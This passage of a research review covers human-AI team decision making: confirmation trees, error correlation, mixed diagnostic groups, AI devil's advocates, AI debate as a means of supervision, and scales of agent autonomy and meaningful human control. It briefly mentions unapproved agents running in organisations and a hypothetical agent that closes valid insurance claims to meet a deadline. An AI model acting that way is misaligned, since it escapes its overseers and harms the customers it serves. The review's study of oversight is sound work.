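Following the AI every time would have been more accurate than the tree in those six datasets, but many organisations can't or won't let an AI decide alone. For them, it is more relevant to compare the tree with AI advice. Berger and colleagues did this in *Beyond AI advice*, on the same ten datasets they used to analyse how people take advice.

For each case, the researchers worked out what the tree would have decided from the AI's answer and the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI. They then compared these decisions with the answers of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree did better in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 points, though the smallest gain, on beer reviews, is too small to matter in practice. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

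The tree also beat advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons and roughly tied in two. It lost the other three, all on fake hotel reviews, where people without help were barely better than chance and so could add little as tie-breakers.

The gain comes from how each arrangement handles disagreements. When people disagreed with a correct AI, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time. Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend and never saw the AI's answer, gave the same answer as a correct AI 71% of the time.

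The opposite happened when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People who saw the AI's advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The table shows these rates applied to the 100 typical cases from the previous section.

| Initial judgements | Cases | Right with AI advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
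| Person and AI both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Only the person right | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73.5 | 77.0 |

The tree gains almost eight cases where only the AI is right and loses more than four where only the person is. The difference of 3.5 is slightly smaller than the pooled estimate because these are rounded averages. The AI alone would also have got 77 right. On average, the tree recovers the accuracy that people lose by rejecting good advice, but it is no more accurate than the AI alone. Its advantage over telling people to accept every answer must therefore come from something other than accuracy.

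### What the tree gives up

Many organisations keep a person in the process to catch the AI's mistakes, and the tree is worse at this than people are. When the AI was wrong, the tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with AI advice, and 17 points less often than people without AI. The tree did better overall only because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements in these data. That share could fall if the AI became less accurate, for instance because a hospital bought a new scanner. Below about 47%, advice would become the better arrangement, assuming people and tie-breakers kept behaving as they did. A hospital that uses the tree would need some way to notice such a decline. Tracking the rate of disagreements might not be enough if the AI's new errors are ones that people make too.

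The 47% rejection rate also shows that the tie-breakers' errors were far from independent of the AI's. If they had been independent, tie-breakers would have been right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Instead, they did worse than a coin flip when the AI was wrong, even though another person had just got the same cases right, so whatever misled the AI often misled them too.

The tree sometimes needs a second person to break a tie. According to the main results, this happened in 22% of cases for book reviews and up to 49% for hotel reviews, although a supplementary table gives 20% for expert endoscopists. The tree would save work in a breast screening programme where two radiologists already read every examination, but it would add work in a clinic where one doctor decides alone. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with a single advised person, so some of the gain may come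 from having another human opinion. A comparison with two advised people would help to separate the effects.

The tree's results depend heavily on the second person, who breaks the ties. In the studies that tested the same people with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted participants into low, middle and high performers. When a high performer broke the ties, the tree beat advice by 17 points for low-performing first judges and by 5.6 points for high-performing ones. When a low performer broke the ties, the tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge first and bring in senior doctors only for disagreements, which would also take less of the senior doctors' time.

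All these results come from calculations on existing data, and nobody in the ten datasets worked as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed and might take more care over it. If she also knew which answer came from the AI, she would be receiving AI advice again, with the usual problems. The first person might become less careful, knowing that a machine will check the result. Any of these effects could change the 4.45-point gain, and only a live trial can show by how much.

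*The hybrid confirmation tree* argues that the procedure "inherently guarantees human agency and accountability" because at least one person has always chosen the final answer. That is true, and it is an advantage over a doctor who approves the AI's suggestion without looking. People also keep practising their skills, because they judge before seeing any AI answer. But no individual in the tree clearly has control over what the AI contributes. The first person can't overrule the AI. In the table above, the tie-breaker sides with the AI against the first person in about 22 of 100 cases, and in about seven of those the first person was right. When the first person and the AI agree, nobody reconsiders the answer. The tree protects independent human judgement better than AI advice does, but it gives the individual less authority over the outcome. Which matters more depends on why the organisation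 wanted a person involved.

### Theoretical limits on combining two judges

The tree breaks ties with a third judge. Another option is to use confidence, following the person when they are sure and the AI is not. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to establish how much any such rule could achieve.

In their model, a person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question and say how confident they are. Each has a certain accuracy and a certain "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The two also have an error correlation. Guo and colleagues make four main claims about rules that use only the two answers and the two confidence levels:

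- Synergy is possible only if the error correlation is below a threshold.
- Above the threshold, no such rule can beat the better of the two.
- The possible gain depends on how much the two differ in metacognitive sensitivity.
- With more than two answer options, the threshold falls. It is the yes-or-no threshold divided by √(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of options.

The proofs assume that confidence follows bell curves with equal spread, that it is reasonably well calibrated, and that nobody's abilities change over time. Guo and colleagues note that overconfident chatbots break the calibration assumption. The limits also don't apply to discussions, where people and AI might reach an answer that neither had at the start.

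The general idea is sound, and simple arithmetic shows why. If a rule can only choose between two answers, it can't be right when both are wrong. The share of cases where both are wrong is

*eH*·*eAI* + correlation × √(*eH*(1 − *eH*)·*eAI*(1 − *eAI*))

where *eH* and *eAI* are the error rates of the person and the AI. Suppose both are right 80% of the time and their error correlation is 0.8. Then both are wrong in 16.8% of cases and they disagree in only 6.4%. Even a perfect method of choosing between them would add just 3.2 points. With independent errors, they would disagree in 32% of cases and a perfect method could add 16 points.

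The exact thresholds are much less reliable. For two equally accurate judges, the paper's formula works out as *a*² / (1 − *a*), where *a* is their accuracy. This gives a correlation threshold of 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 3.2 at 80%. A correlation can't be higher than 1, so a threshold of 3.2 would rule out nothing, yet the paper gives the threshold at 80% as 0.8. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only near chance, and few organisations would use judges that close to guessing. The bounds on the gain can also be impossible. When the two judges' sensitivities differ by 1, the lower bound is a gain of about 20 points, even if the better judge is already right 90% of the time and could gain at most 10.

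The paper's data do support the importance of error correlation. Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 pairings of a person and an AI model that had sorted the same images into 16 categories. Combining the answers added 4.2 points on average in pairs whose error correlation was below the estimated threshold, and 0.3 points in pairs above it, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

They also use their theory to explain why most human-AI teams in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues failed to achieve synergy, saying that most pairs probably make too many of the same errors. This goes beyond the evidence, because nearly all the teams in that review used advice. People's difficulty in judging advice could produce the same result even if the errors were completely independent.

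### Mixed groups in medical diagnosis

The tree and the bounds mostly deal with choosing from a fixed set of answers, but a doctor seeing a new patient has thousands of possible diagnoses to consider. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined open-ended diagnoses from doctors and language models. They used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 sets of diagnoses from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, received the same information, and each listed its five most likely diagnoses.

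First, software matched each free-text diagnosis to a standard medical dictionary, so that two names for the same disease counted as one. Each diagnosis then got one point if it was ranked first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and so on. Zöller and colleagues multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

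Suppose a doctor has a weight of 1 and lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second. A model with a weight of 1.5 lists the clot first, heart failure second and pneumonia third. Pneumonia gets 1 + 1.5/3 = 1.5 points, the clot gets 1/2 + 1.5 = 2 points, and heart failure gets 1.5/2 = 0.75 points. The group's first diagnosis is the clot, with pneumonia second.

Groups that combined doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, single models, groups of doctors or groups of models. Four of the five models beat the average doctor, and all five combined did better than 85% of doctors, yet adding a single doctor to the models still improved accuracy. Adding even the weakest model to a group of doctors generally improved accuracy slightly.

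Zöller and colleagues attribute this to doctors and models making different errors. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual doctor had listed it, usually in first place. The errors still overlap considerably. Doctors missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases and the best model in 34%, so if their errors were independent, both would have missed it in about 17% of cases. The published figures imply that both missed it in about 24%.

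This is stronger evidence for synergy than the tree provides, because the mixed groups beat the AI alone. Ranked lists and weights give the rule more information than a single yes or no. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and if newer ones make fewer of the mistakes that doctors can correct, a single doctor will add less. The cases were also written summaries, in which someone had already decided what information mattered.

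### Crowds of people and copies of one model

In medicine, the AI judgements came from five different models, but Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, ran a single model, GPT-4o, many times on two tests of emotion recognition. In each test, participants see photographs of people's eyes and choose which of several words best describes what each person is feeling. On the older test, people averaged 71% and GPT-4o 90%. On the newer one, which shows people of more ethnic backgrounds, people averaged 62% and GPT-4o 83%.

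Akben and colleagues then simulated crowds of 5 to 90 members by drawing from thousands of people's answers and 100 GPT-4o runs on each test. Each crowd chose its members' most common answer. Crowds of people did better than crowds of GPT-4o runs, even though the average person did much worse than the average run. Crowds that mixed people with GPT-4o runs did better than either.

The likely reason is that the model's errors were correlated across runs. The runs' scores varied by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 13 or 14 for people, which suggests that the runs mostly gave the same answers. Ninety such runs will repeat the same mistakes, while people's individual mistakes tend to cancel out. People made up about 90% of the mixed crowds, so the model's votes formed a small bloc that could change the result only where people were closely divided. This is encouraging for large crowds,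 but it is little evidence about a team of two or three people and an AI, and few workplaces can ask dozens of people about every decision.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment closer to that size, in which Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested groups of 2 to 16 members. Mixed groups again did better than groups of only people or only language models. Abels and Lenaerts attribute this to the same trade-off, in which the models are individually more accurate and the people are more varied.

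### Forecasting

A group can combine probability forecasts by averaging them. Forecasts are usually scored by squared error, where lower is better. Suppose a person gives an event a 60% chance and an AI gives it 80%, so their combined forecast is 70%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, and the combined forecast scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their errors are 0.36 and 0.64, which average 0.50, and the combined forecast scores 0.49. In both cases, the combined forecast's error is 0.01 lower than the average of the two separate errors. If both had said 80%, averaging would have made no difference.

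This limits what an organisation can gain by adding more AI models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, and that the best combinations included models such as Grok 4, whose forecasts differed more from the others'. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one whose forecasts duplicate the group's. In principle, that is a good reason to include people even when AI forecasts are better on average.

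It is less clear whether people add enough. Two of the six datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree* contain geopolitical forecasts. One pairs 111 people with a statistical model on 52 questions, and the other pairs 500 people with a language model on 422. In both, the tree did better than a majority vote of three people but worse than the AI alone. However, the tree reduces every forecast to yes or no, which loses the difference between 55% and 95%, so averaging the probabilities might do better.

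The survey argues that studies should compare AI systems and mixed groups with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record, as well as with general crowds. A mixed group that beats a general crowd may still do worse than a few very good forecasters.

More accurate forecasts also don't always lead to better results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a study of companies forecasting demand for their products. In that study, AI support made the forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but it also lowered total sales.

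## Group discussions in which an AI takes part

Averages, votes and the hybrid confirmation tree combine judgements that people and AI have already made. In a discussion, people can also share information, point out mistakes and change their minds, so a group can reach an answer that no member had at the start.

Suppose three people on a hiring panel are choosing between two applicants, Anna and Ben. All three know the same two good things about Anna, and each knows one different good thing about Ben. If they voted without sharing what they know, all three would vote for Anna, so she would win however the votes were weighted. If they told each other what they know, they would have three points in favor of Ben and two in favor of Anna.

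Real groups often fail to do this because they spend most of their time discussing information that everyone already has. An AI that has read only the shared file would probably favour Anna too, which would give the panel one more reason not to look further.

Discussion also weakens the independence that pooling needs, because social influence can make people's errors more correlated. In the earlier example, a majority vote of three people was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for each person alone, because their errors were independent. If two of them adopt whatever the first speaker says, that gain disappears. Guo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Lorenz and others, which found that social influence makes opinions less diverse and can make a group less accurate.

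If all three people instead adopt the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, the group is right more often than it would be by voting. But their agreement is no longer a check on the AI, even though anyone reading the minutes would still see a unanimous decision by three people.

### Memory, attention and reasoning

Anita Woolley, Pranav Gupta and Christoph Riedl explain collective intelligence by three group processes. Collective memory means knowing who knows what and drawing on that knowledge. Collective attention means coordinating what members focus on and when. Collective reasoning means agreeing on goals and working out how to reach them. In these terms, the hiring panel had all the facts it needed but failed at collective memory, because nobody realised that the others knew different things about Ben.

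*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) provides the best evidence for this account. It combines data from 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and uses factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain a pattern of scores. A model with memory, attention and reasoning beneath one general ability fitted the data better than other plausible models, especially for established groups that had time to learn to work together. This supports the account as a description of how groups differ, but it does not show what happens to the three processes when an AI joins, or that improving one of them would improve the group's decisions.

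Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, extend the account to groups with AI members. Their framework has five design principles:

- define the goals and constraints
- divide the roles
- organise what the team attends to and how it questions its answers
- build shared stores of knowledge
- keep training and evaluating the team

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, Woolley, a co-author, says that AI should expand what people can notice, remember and reason through, while people provide context, judgement and accountability.

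The framework is a proposal that combines existing research. Some of its parts have experimental support or at least a first test. In an exploratory analysis, the 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Experiments with groups have tried an AI that questions the group's answer and an AI that supplies missing facts. None of those experiments tested the recommendations on shared knowledge stores and continuous training, or the framework as a whole.

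### Groups rely on AI advice more than individuals do

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online workers to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool that several US states have used. Ninety-three workers decided alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups, which discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer. After practice rounds in which they learned how often COMPAS was right, each person or group judged six defendants.

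| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

Groups followed COMPAS significantly more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but the two did not differ significantly in accuracy. COMPAS was right for about 57% of the defendants in the pool. In 100 such cases, a group would accept about seven more correct predictions than an individual and about six more wrong ones, so the two effects nearly cancel. Groups were no better than individuals at telling right advice from wrong. The acceptance rates give a *d′*, the signal detection measure of this ability, of about 0.26 for individuals and 0.24 for groups.

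In their later work, Chiang and colleagues suggest that some members treat the AI's answer as a starting point, while others go along with the majority or want to avoid conflict. Another possible reason, based on the chat logs, is that some groups used COMPAS as a tiebreaker when members could not agree. One participant wrote, "let's just go with the machine".

Tiebreaking alone could explain most of the result. Every group started with three members, but 43 of the 92 ended up with two because someone dropped out or stopped responding. If each member followed COMPAS as often as the individuals did, groups of three took a majority vote, and pairs went with COMPAS whenever they disagreed, groups would follow COMPAS in about 77% of the cases where it is right and 65% of those where it is wrong. These rates are close to the 76% and 68% that Chiang and colleagues observed. The chat logs can't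 confirm that pairs always settled ties this way, or that members judged independently, which the calculation also assumes. Comparing pairs with groups of three would be a simple test. If the explanation is right, the result could have occurred without anyone persuading anyone else, and a rule for settling ties might prevent much of the overreliance.

Groups also had some advantages. When they correctly rejected a wrong prediction, they were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on White ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. This smaller gap is surprising because groups relied more on COMPAS, which wrongly predicts reoffending more often for Black defendants. But groups and individuals did not differ significantly on any of the other fairness measures,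 so the accuracy finding needs to be replicated.

Chiang and colleagues found that groups relied on COMPAS less when their members had differed more in how they weighed race and the seriousness of the charge while judging cases without AI. But these groups were neither more accurate nor fairer than the others.

The experiment also asked participants, once they had learned the true outcomes, to divide the credit or blame for each decision between themselves, the AI and any teammates. For correct decisions, individuals gave the AI 0.89 of an equal share and group members gave it 0.96. For wrong decisions, there was no significant difference, so there is no sign that groups blamed the AI more than individuals did. But because the measure adjusts for the number of parties, it can't show whether each person took less responsibility simply because there were more people to share it.

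### An AI that plays devil's advocate

Groups have long tried to prevent hasty agreement by asking one member to argue against the prevailing view. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes two weaknesses of this technique. The objections lack authenticity because everyone knows the person is playing a part, and the person risks being less accepted by the group. An AI has no standing in the group to lose, so it could avoid the social risk, but its objections might still lack authenticity.

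Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested the idea with 350 people in 120 groups, again on reoffending. This time each member made a prediction before seeing the AI's. The group then discussed the case, and the majority of the members' final predictions became the group's decision. The experimenters deliberately trained their risk model, RiskComp, on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences. In the experiment, it predicted correctly for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

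Some groups discussed the cases by themselves. The others had a devil's advocate based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. It objected either to RiskComp's prediction or to the group's initial majority view, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

Of these four designs, only the one that challenged RiskComp and replied throughout significantly improved accuracy over having no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269), which on a yes-or-no task is at most about seven percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the interval barely excludes zero and one of four comparisons could easily reach that level by chance. The gain also came mostly from the kinds of defendants included in RiskComp's training data. For the group missing from that data, where a critic was most needed, the devil's advocate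 did not reliably reduce overreliance.

That failure makes sense, because the devil's advocate had RiskComp's prediction but no information about how the model had been trained. It objected to every prediction, right or wrong, so the group couldn't use its objections to judge whether a given prediction was likely to be wrong. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the devil's advocate information about the training data. It could then object more strongly when the model has little relevant training data.

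Groups using the design that improved accuracy had much longer discussions, but their members rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate. They also rated their own performance lowest of all the groups, although it was the best. An organisation that chose its meeting software by staff satisfaction might reject the version that helped most. Some of the members' irritation was probably avoidable, since the devil's advocate repeated itself and asked about facts that nobody had.

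Challenging the majority had no significant effect. The arguments may not have been persuasive enough, or they may have discouraged people from talking, since discussions were shorter when the interactive version challenged the majority than when it challenged RiskComp.

### Debate between AIs, followed by discussion

In a different arrangement, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it with single judges and groups of judges.

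The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology. The 507 human participants chose between a true and a false claim, read their material (a debate, for most of them), and chose again. In one condition, two to four people then discussed the question for up to ten minutes with a neutral human coordinator. In another, one person discussed it with two AI models, each instructed to defend one side. Carro and colleagues also used the participants' existing answers to calculate what groups would have decided by voting.

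| Human judges | Correct before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| People discussing together | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The gains from the debate were statistically significant for single judges and for both kinds of vote. Discussion after the debate added no statistically significant gain in either condition. Voting produced the largest gains, but it started from a lower level, and a majority vote ended almost exactly where discussion did. The results are therefore a reason to skip discussion to save time, but they do not show that discussion makes decisions worse. Weighting votes by confidence is plausible because 74% of judgements with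 a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61% of all judgements.

A single AI adviser helped participants less than two AIs arguing opposite sides. When one AI argued for one answer and participants could question it, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The AI argued for the false claim in about half of these cases, so the result is weak evidence about an adviser that tries to give the correct answer.

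Convergence was clearer when Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with weaker AI models. They instructed some models to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one, then formed panels in which one side or the other had a majority of one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% of judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Requiring consensus also reduced the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%, and most of the loss came from panels whose majority had started with the true belief.

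When no consensus was required, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it in 26% of cases, while those with the wrong answer corrected it in 18%, even though judges with true beliefs were more confident on average. This pattern reversed in panels of different AI models, clearly so with seven judges, and discussion then raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. A company that has several copies of one model discuss a question may therefore get agreement without much checking. However, the judges in this experiment were told what to believe, and models that had formed their own views might defend them differently.

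### Agents that speak up in meetings

Besides advising on or criticising an answer, an AI can look for facts that the group lacks. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that follows a conversation, searches the internet when it detects a gap, and posts what it finds without being asked. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, and the experiment used the company's own agents on its commercial platform, Thinkscape. The groups met by text chat, so the study shows little about how people would react to an AI that interrupts a spoken conversation.

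Groups of four or five baseball fans forecast the results of 34 games, with four and a half minutes for each forecast. They predicted either which team would win or whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line. On each question, half of the groups had the agent, and the groups swapped for the next one. This is a good design because every game had forecasts with and without the agent, and the same groups worked under both conditions.

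When predicting winners, groups with the agent were right 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for groups without it, leaving out a few forecasts too close to call. With the agent, the average forecast error was 25% lower. For total runs, groups were right 41.2% of the time with the agent and 44.9% without it, not a reliable difference. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the agent helps only people who already know something about the task, since the fans seemed to be guessing at total runs. That may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and a direct test of whether the agent's effect differed between the two kinds of question fell just short of significance (p = 0.059).

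It is also unclear whether the agent helped by speaking up unprompted. It could find recent statistics and expert opinions online, and the groups might have done just as well if they had been given a page of the same information before they started. Comparing the agent with such a page, and with an agent that only answers questions, would help show how much of the benefit came from the information and how much from the interruptions. The company's software also worked out each group's forecast from its chat messages, so the experiment is worth repeating with forecasts that participants enter themselves.

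The agent sent 18% of the messages in its groups, and people wrote as often with it as without it. In the closing survey, 77% of respondents thought their groups had made their smartest forecasts with the agent. But they were judging both kinds of question together, and the agent clearly helped with only one.

### Adviser, critic, facilitator or voting member

The table compares the roles an AI can take, using the results of these experiments. A dash means that they provide no result.

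| Role | Accuracy | Dissent | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | No significant difference between groups and individuals | Some groups let the AI settle disagreements | Groups gave the AI more credit for correct decisions, but not more blame for wrong ones |
| Critic | Small gain in one of four designs | Longer discussions, but less satisfied members in the design that helped | – |
| Fact-finder | Gain on one of two kinds of question | People wrote as much as before | – |

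None of the experiments tested an AI whose main job was to run the discussion, but two of them suggest what such a facilitator could do. The interactive devil's advocates sometimes invited quiet members to speak, although nobody had programmed them to. Schumann and colleagues also describe a 2024 trial, co-authored by Woolley, in which groups choosing a fantasy baseball team could ask an AI questions. Members of groups with the AI contributed more evenly. This is promising because even participation is associated with higher collective intelligence, but the trial did not properly measure whether the decisions were better. For the hiring panel, a useful facilitator would ask each person what they know about Ben that the others might not. This would improve collective memory without giving the panel an AI opinion to converge on.

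An AI can also be a full member of a group, with a vote. According to Chiang and colleagues, Zheng and others gave an AI the same right to discuss and vote as the people in a group, but people still treated it as secondary because it took little part in the group's social life. Knowing that a partner is a machine can change behaviour in other settings too. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which two players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when the partners didn't know they were bots. A good contribution from an AI member might therefore count for less than the same contribution from a person.

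In a small group, however, even an AI that people treat as secondary can have a lot of power, because a single vote decides the outcome whenever the others split evenly. Suppose two people judge independently and are each right 70% of the time. They disagree in 42% of cases, and an AI with one vote decides all of those. With four such people, the AI would break a tie in only 26% of cases.

An AI can gain this power without a formal vote. Yasseri and colleagues note that a machine's outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, even though the machine doesn't understand its role as a human would. In the reoffending experiment, COMPAS was officially only an adviser, but the pairs who followed it because they could not agree gave it the casting vote. Their decisions would still be recorded as joint decisions by two people.

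## Deciding what the AI may settle, do or only suggest

A boundary set in advance could have stopped COMPAS from breaking ties in the reoffending experiment, for example by sending tied cases to another person. "The AI only advises" would not have been enough, because it leaves several questions open:

- Which cases may the AI settle without a person?
- When may people see its answer?
- Which of its actions need approval?
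- When must it hand a case back?
- Who can stop it?

An organisation can answer one of these questions carefully and forget the others. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage, and no specialist checked its results at the point of care. It detected 87.2% of those who had the condition and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. Here the AI settles this whole type of case, which answers the first question. A clinic that adopted the software would still have to decide what happens to images the software can't grade, and who switches it off if its results get worse.

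The last question is easy to neglect with AI agents, which take actions as well as giving answers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares using an agent with granting power of attorney, which has to be in writing, name a person, set limits and let the person who granted it take it back. The paper claims that control handed to agents today meets none of these conditions, which is probably too sweeping. But people can't stop an agent they don't know about, and the paper cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work. Only a fifth had a set procedure for taking agents out of service. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough at best.

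### Levels of automation and autonomy

Engineers have long tried to place such arrangements on a scale. The best-known one comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised it for the remote control of undersea vehicles, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. In its usual form, the computer does the following at each level:

1. It gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
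3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if a person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then carries it out.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

For a team that is short of time, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. At level 5, nothing happens until someone gets to the case, so an overworked team builds up a backlog that is easy to notice. At level 6, the action goes ahead even if nobody has reviewed it, and that is hard to notice.

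A single level of automation is too coarse to describe most systems. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed separate levels for four functions: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system that scores X-rays automatically but leaves treatment to a doctor would rank high on analysis and low on action.

Recent scales for AI agents focus on what the user still does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five user roles, illustrated with a user researching the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an *operator*, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. As a *collaborator*, the user divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its work at any time. As a *consultant*, the user gives feedback while the agent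 leads, and may be able to pause it and ask for changes, but cannot take over or edit its work directly. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it needs permission in specified risky situations. As an *observer*, the user can only monitor the agent, according to the TrustX summary of the scale.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy, and that greater capability does not determine it. A very capable agent can still be required to ask before every step. A better model is therefore not enough reason to stop requiring approval, though it may be a reason to test whether approval is still worth the time. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has a lot of autonomy, even though it can do very little.

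Level names can cause confusion because different scales use the same name for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. In one, the "consultant" at level 2 is the AI, which helps only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant at level 3 is the user, and the agent leads. A contract for "consultant-level" AI could mean either arrangement. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five more levels and matches them only to approximate ranges on the ten-level scale.

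Levels also describe what people may do, which can be very different from what they actually do. The level is the same whether an approver reads every request or clicks "yes" to all of them. Since the agent asks an approver only about specified situations, whoever specifies those situations may have more control than the approver.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have come at the problem from the side of responsibility. In debates about autonomous weapons, critics worried that a machine could kill someone unlawfully and nobody would be properly responsible, which they called a "responsibility gap". The proposed remedy was "meaningful human control", but few people said exactly what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two necessary conditions:

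- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Suppose an insurer's AI recommends refusing any claim without a receipt, and a customer's house burns down, destroying the receipts. A sensible claims handler would treat the fire as a reason to make an exception. If the AI can't take that reason into account and the handler has no chance to, the arrangement fails the tracking condition.

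Recording a name in a log isn't enough to trace a decision to a responsible person. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the person must understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. A handler who signs the refusal without knowing how the AI reached it doesn't meet that description. The developer may understand the AI well but not know that the insurer uses it this way.

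The hardest question about tracking is whose reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that the original framework leaves this open, and that a system can track immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track more distant ones. For example, an agent told by a manager to clear the backlog by Friday might close every claim with a missing document, which follows the instruction but defeats the company's purpose of paying valid claims. The paper also discusses an argument that the system has to respond to good reasons, not just to whatever motivates the person in charge. This seems right when a manager wants to cheat customers, but it makes the condition much harder to test, because the team first has to agree on which reasons are good. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise notes that tracking is not value neutral.

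Meaningful human control also differs from human control as defined earlier, which has to lie with people in the team. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that meaningful human control exists as long as both conditions hold for some of the people involved. Conscientious designers might therefore satisfy them on behalf of a hospital whose radiologists can't reject any of the AI's output. An organisation that says its AI is under meaningful human control should be able to say who has that control.

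### Deferral as a threshold rule

The simplest way to divide cases is by the AI's confidence. Under deferral, the team sets a threshold. If the AI's confidence in its answer reaches the threshold, the answer is final, and if not, a person decides the case. The team's accuracy is

(share the AI settles × its accuracy on them) + (share people take × their accuracy on them)

Suppose an AI has high confidence in 700 of 1,000 cases and is right in 97% of those. People take the other 300 and are right in 85% of them:

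0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.934

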